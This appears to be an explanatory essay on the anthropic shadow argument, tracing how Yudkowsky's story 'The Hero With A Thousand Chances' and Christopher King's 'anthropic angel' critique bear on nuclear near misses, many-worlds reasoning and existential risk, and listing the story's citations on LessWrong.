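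King generalised this with what he called "anthropic undeath". He supposed that the dead player continues to exist as an agent who can only do nothing, and that every outcome is worth as much as before. The best policy must be the same, since doing nothing has the same effects as being dead. But this player never stops existing, so there is no selection effect to correct for. One reader objected that a ghost might still enjoy or suffer something, which would change what a person should choose. King answered that undeath, as he defined it, begins only when all experience has ended. More seriously, the argument applies only to people who could have planned ahead. King conceded that he couldn't strictly apply it to the Cold War, which happened before he was born, though he thought it would be very unnatural for the rules to have changed at his birth.

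The best reply to King used several coins. Each is equally likely to be fair or always to land zero, and the player dies only if they all land one together. With two coins, a player might survive many rounds, see each coin land one at different times, and correctly conclude that both are fair and that the next toss has a one in four chance of being fatal. This looks like a shadow because the player has survived a long time and still ends up with an alarming estimate. King agreed with the calculation but denied that death had anything to do with it. If two ones revealed a diamond instead of killing the player, the same tosses would give a one in four chance of finding it, and nobody would speak of a "diamond shadow". His critic later wrote that they basically agreed. The example does show that near misses matter, because they can prove that a disaster is possible even though it has never happened.

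### Nuclear war in many worlds

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology* (Reed, 2022) bases the best defence of the anthropic shadow on several such near misses with nuclear weapons. In 1961 a bomber carrying two nuclear weapons broke up over North Carolina, and a single switch prevented one of them from exploding. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine trapped off Cuba, refused to consent to firing its nuclear torpedo. In 1980 a dropped wrench led to an explosion that threw a nine-megaton warhead out of its silo in Arkansas. In 1995 Russia mistook a scientific rocket for a missile. If each incident had an even chance of ending in catastrophe, humanity had a one in sixteen chance of getting through all four.

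Reed then assumes that there are many worlds. If half of them have had a nuclear war that killed 95% of their people, then 95% of those alive in the 2020s are in worlds that haven't. Even if 95% of worlds have had the war, slightly more than half of the living are in the peaceful ones. So it isn't surprising to live in a peaceful world, and the absence of nuclear war there doesn't prove that deterrence works.

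This argument is better than the calculation with η because it doesn't confuse the chance of an eruption with its frequency in the record. Suppose that either 95% or 5% of worlds have had the war. If only one world existed, finding it at peace would favour the lower figure by 19 to 1. But if there are many, and you think of yourself as a random person alive in the 2020s, your chance of being in a peaceful world is 51% if the figure is 95% and 99.7% if it is 5%, so the evidence favours the lower figure by only about two to one. If the war left no survivors, the evidence would favour neither figure, which is the strong anthropic shadow, derived without an arithmetical mistake.

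The result depends on counting only people alive in the 2020s. If we also count an equal number of people who lived before the danger in every world, the chance of finding yourself in the peaceful 2020s becomes 4.6% on the first hypothesis and 49% on the second. The odds rise from 2 to 1 to about 11 to 1, and they approach 19 to 1 as we count more of the earlier population. Under SIA they are 19 to 1 from the start. Reed denies relying on SSA and claims to need only the assumption that other universes would undermine the argument from a finely tuned universe to God. But moving from "most people see peace" to "peace is weak evidence" requires some rule about whom to count.

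In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (October 2026), Brewer, Lewis and Goodman offer such a rule. They propose that a reasoner, Alice, should multiply the probability that someone with exactly her memories exists by the probability that she would be the one picked from all the observers there are. The method agrees with SSA about the doomsday argument. They also argue that the choice of whom to count doesn't affect the answer, as long as the group is large enough for the question. If Alice wants to know what share of British people are Welsh, she must count at least all of Britain. They write about life on other planets and don't discuss nuclear war, but their rule seems to weigh against counting only people in the 2020s. The question is how many worlds get through the nuclear age intact, so the count should include the people who were there at the start.

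The same method is much kinder to the shadow when a catastrophe comes before there are any observers. Brewer and colleagues consider a universe with N places where life could begin. Let θ be the chance that it does so at any one of them, and φ the chance that conscious observers follow. Alice's existence then favours different values of θ and φ in proportion to

1 − (1 − θφ)ᴺ,

which is the chance that observers arise anywhere at all. With a million suitable planets, this is almost exactly 1 whether θφ is one in ten or one in a thousand. Her existence rules out only values well below one in a million. Since φ covers everything that has to go right between the first cell and the first observer, including the asteroids and supervolcanoes that might have ended life on the way, the fact that humans evolved tells her very little about how common such disasters are. Thomas would disagree, because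 he counts it as evidence that life lasted on the Earth in particular, and frequent disasters would have made that unlikely however many other planets there are.

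## How has the story been used in discussions of existential risk?

Christopher King mentions the story twice in *Anthropically Blind*, the 2023 post that contains his deadly coin example. The first mention is easy to misread because King is describing the anthropic shadow as a believer would, and he rejects the whole approach as mistaken a few lines later. One of the lessons he lists is that humanity will probably die out soon because it is so early in its existence, and he refers the reader to *The Hero With A Thousand Chances* for more on this.

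The story is an odd reference for that lesson, because the lesson comes from the doomsday argument, which Yudkowsky's hero never uses. He thinks Aerhien's world is doomed because the Dust grows stronger each time and nothing is holding it back.

### King's new hero

The second mention is a parody in which King rewrites the council scene for a later hero. The previous hero had tried to build a nuclear bomb but didn't get far, because the uranium mine contained a magical artifact that turned half the miners into zombies. The zombies then started eating the Dust. He credited the "Shades of Ahntharhapik", a pun on the anthropic shadow, and warned that the shades wouldn't help next time. He told the council to summon someone else from his world to continue the weapons programme.

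The new hero scorns his predecessor, who, as he understands it, was telling the council that each time they survived was evidence that they were bad at surviving. He says that if a thousand coin tosses all come up heads, people should check whether both sides of the coin are heads. He argues that worlds that were bad at surviving died long ago, so a world that can still summon him probably has something real helping it survive.

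Yudkowsky's own readers had made this objection in 2009. King's hero also asks what kind of protector would produce such a strange history. Perhaps something reruns the world whenever the Dust wins, and keeps only the runs in which people survive. In most of those runs, something fairly likely would have gone right, so the Dust would have lost for good long ago. If a final victory over the Dust also caused a rerun, the usual result would be a more sensible stalemate. Or perhaps the world branches only at the moment of death. Then rescues would come as late as possible, so that a gun fired at you would go off and the bullet would bounce. Zombies in a uranium mine fit neither pattern, and the hero concludes that he is in a fantasy novel or a piece of fan fiction.

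King invented the zombies, so he could make the rescue as silly as he liked. The nuclear near misses of the Cold War look quite different, because they can be explained without an author arranging the outcome. A safety switch worked as intended over North Carolina, and an officer off Cuba withheld the consent that the rules required.

### The anthropic angel

King calls any real mechanism that keeps saving people from death an "anthropic angel". Superman would be one if he existed and were sabotaging the Large Hadron Collider because he thought it was dangerous. So would something outside the universe that rewinds it after each disaster. King also includes quantum immortality, the idea that people always find themselves in a branch where they survive. One commenter pointed out that these mechanisms can overlap, since after ten failures of a deadly collider, an alien might have stopped it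 in most of the surviving branches.

King introduced the angel to answer the objection that if a zillion collider failures would make him accept the anthropic shadow, a few should persuade him a little. He replies that a zillion failures would instead be evidence for an angel. Under the anthropic shadow, the next attempt is as dangerous as the first. But an angel that has stepped in every time so far will probably step in again, so each rescue is a reason to trust it more. King says he wouldn't protest against a deadly collider if accidents kept stopping it. Yudkowsky's hero teaches the council the reverse, that what they remember happening will never happen for them again.

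To show that death isn't special, King imagines a forgetful man whose lucky fedora keeps being saved from loss by strange coincidences. The man could reason that he can't observe situations in which the hat is missing while he is wearing it, and so grow more and more worried about losing it. It would be more sensible to conclude that something is protecting the hat. A believer in the anthropic shadow could object that a man who loses his hat is still there to notice.

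A case from the comments bears more directly on that objection. Someone spends an hour in a sealed box with a radioactive nucleus that has a half-life of one minute and will kill him if it decays. He has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of surviving, or about one in a quintillion, yet he comes out alive. He might say that this doesn't count against quantum mechanics, because he could never have observed anything else. The reply was that physicists outside the box have just seen a result at almost nine sigmas, well beyond the five-sigma standard for a discovery, and would reject his account of the experiment. Once he has come out and talked to them, he has no good reason to disagree. If there was even a one in a million chance that somebody had forgotten to put the nucleus in, that explanation is about a trillion times more likely than luck.

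The "angel" that keeps preventing disaster can be something mundane. Another commenter imagined a cleaning company whose incompetence keeps breaking the collider. The accidents would continue until someone replaced the company. How far to trust an angel therefore depends on what it is, and a long record of rescues may not reveal that.

King accepts that people who worry about their angel failing might still be cautious, and they would have good reason to be. If an angel has a fixed reliability, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the first battle, then by Laplace's rule the chance of a 38th rescue after 37 is 38/39, or about 97%. But the chance of another 37 in a row is only 38/75, or about 51%. So a council that believed in the angel should still want to end the war, as Yudkowsky's hero proposes.

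A shorter record gives much less reason for trust. One commenter said that someone who has won several rounds of Russian roulette should still stop playing. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, about 40% of players survive five rounds, so chance can easily explain a player's survival without an angel.

King says that no number of collider failures or nuclear close calls would convince him of the shadow. He would count it in the shadow's favour if people who applied the idea to personal dangers such as car crashes made consistently better decisions than people who didn't. He has never seen anyone try this except as a joke, and he expects it to go badly. The test is fair for drivers because other people can count the ones who die, but it wouldn't work for human extinction because nobody would be left to count.

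### What the hero and Aerhien can each learn

One commenter thought King had the story partly wrong. The commenter imagined a huge number of planets, far apart, each fighting the Dust and summoning a random hero for every battle. The planet that summons you has survived 1,079 battles, another has survived 2,181, and a third died in its 129th. You could not have been summoned to a planet that was already dead or had already defeated the Dust. And perhaps you are entry number 1,080 in the council's database, so you could only be summoned for the 1,080th battle. In that case you can learn very little from the record, and you may well die in the next attack. But Aerhien has watched herself survive 1,079 times, which the commenter considered a great deal of evidence that there is an angel.

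The database matters more than it seems to. If 1,024 planets fight each battle at even odds, they summon roughly 2,000 heroes for the first eleven battles, and only one of those heroes hears about ten victories. If a hero could have been summoned for any battle, hearing about ten victories is surprising, and he should suspect a protector almost as strongly as Aerhien does. The record is uninformative only if he was always going to be summoned for the eleventh battle, and the story gives no sign of this.

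The commenter's explanation also requires a vast number of planets. At even odds, only about one in 10³²⁵ would survive 1,079 battles, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. An infinite universe would contain planets that survived by luck, but if even one planet in a million had a real protector, practically all the survivors would be protected planets.

King agreed that the hero and Aerhien should technically start with different probabilities, and said he had left this out because it was complicated. A hero can consider that things may only start going wrong once the council summons him. But King still thought the commenter's explanation was poor. The fewer things that have to go right, the more worlds survive, so there should be far more worlds in a sensible stalemate than worlds saved by one absurd accident after another. He concluded that a Counter-Force that only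 looks like coincidence was still more likely. This argument depends on the victories being absurd, and wouldn't work if Aerhien's records described 1,079 competent campaigns.

King's concession is a problem for his parody, in which the new hero tells the council, "We can't agree to disagree." The line apparently refers to a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann, under which two people must end up agreeing if they start with the same probabilities and each knows what the other has concluded. The theorem doesn't apply if the hero and Aerhien start with different probabilities.

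The same problem arises with nuclear war. Someone who remembers the Cuban missile crisis is in Aerhien's position, and her grandson, born after the Cold War, is in the hero's. On the commenter's view, she can treat the decades without a nuclear war as evidence that the danger was limited, but he can't, even though they have read the same history books. It is hard to believe that the risk of nuclear war depends on which of them is estimating it.

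### Other references to the story

The page for *The Hero With A Thousand Chances* lists 16 links to it from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible. The earliest is from 24 August 2009, less than four weeks after the story appeared, and the latest is from 6 August 2026. Eleven are in comments and five are in posts, two of which are copies of the same forecasting newsletter from May 2021. The list doesn't show whether books or academic papers have used the story.

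Many of the links come from discussions that, judging by their titles, are about other subjects, including universal basic income, contrarianism and the complexity of physical theories. One is in a welcome thread for newcomers. A 2022 post, *Challenges to Yudkowsky's Pronoun Reform Proposal*, may link to the story because of how he wrote it. Yudkowsky used a random number generator to choose the hero's gender, and it came up female. He overruled the result because he couldn't make Aerhien a man, and two characters called "she" would have made the dialogue harder to follow.

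Six of the titles, including King's, concern survival or anthropic reasoning. One is *2 Anthropic Questions*, a 2012 post by abramdemski, and another is from a 2016 discussion of quantum immortality in a later story by Yudkowsky. The other three are from discussions where commenters linked to the story: *How Inevitable Was Modern Human Civilization* (2009), *Survival Without Dignity* (2024) and a 2026 essay on simulations. The 2009 question had also come up in the comments on the story itself, where one reader thought that several things in human history nearly hadn't happened, such as life arising on a planet barely large enough for sentient beings to evolve.

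The story has had less influence on the argument about the anthropic shadow than one might expect from its popularity. In LessWrong's *Anthropics* index, the story has 172 points and King's post has 43. Two other posts in the index, *Anthropics Doesn't Explain Why the Cold War Stayed Cold* (2014) and *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, which came out four weeks after King's post, do not link to the story.

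*Generalized Atheism Rules Out "Inaccurate Simulation"-ism* (2026) argues that the evidence against a god who intervenes in the world is equally good evidence against a simulator who does. The essay first appeared on Facebook in January 2017, when people were joking that Donald Trump's election proved they were living in a simulation. Prediction markets had given Trump a one in five chance, and events with those odds should happen about one time in five. Anyone who counts his victory as a sign of interference must also count all the times the likely outcome happened.

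That is a good argument against a simulator with wide interests, but a weaker one against something like the Counter-Force, which leaves everything else alone. One commenter, probably the one who linked to the story, raised a similar point about the religious version of the argument, in which a victory for Trump's opponents would have ended the world and God performed a miracle to prevent it. The commenter suggested that people should expect to see a miracle when the stakes are that high, and that it makes little difference whether they call it "anthropics" or "eucatastrophe", Tolkien's word for a sudden happy turn in a story.

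The numbers give this little support. Markets gave Trump a one in five chance of winning, so a protector who was certain to arrange his victory would make it five times as likely. Someone who began with odds of a million to one against such a protector would need to see nine such upsets in a row before believing in it. If there is no protector, the result is no evidence about the stakes, because Trump's chance of winning was one in five whether or not the alternative was deadly.

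Another commenter on the essay applied the idea to AI, suggesting that if humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence in some undignified and very unlikely way, that might be fairly strong evidence of a simulation in which someone had selected for survival. The commenter's gut feeling was that this theory is very silly. The theory also requires survivors to be confident that their survival was unlikely, which would be difficult for a danger they had faced only once.
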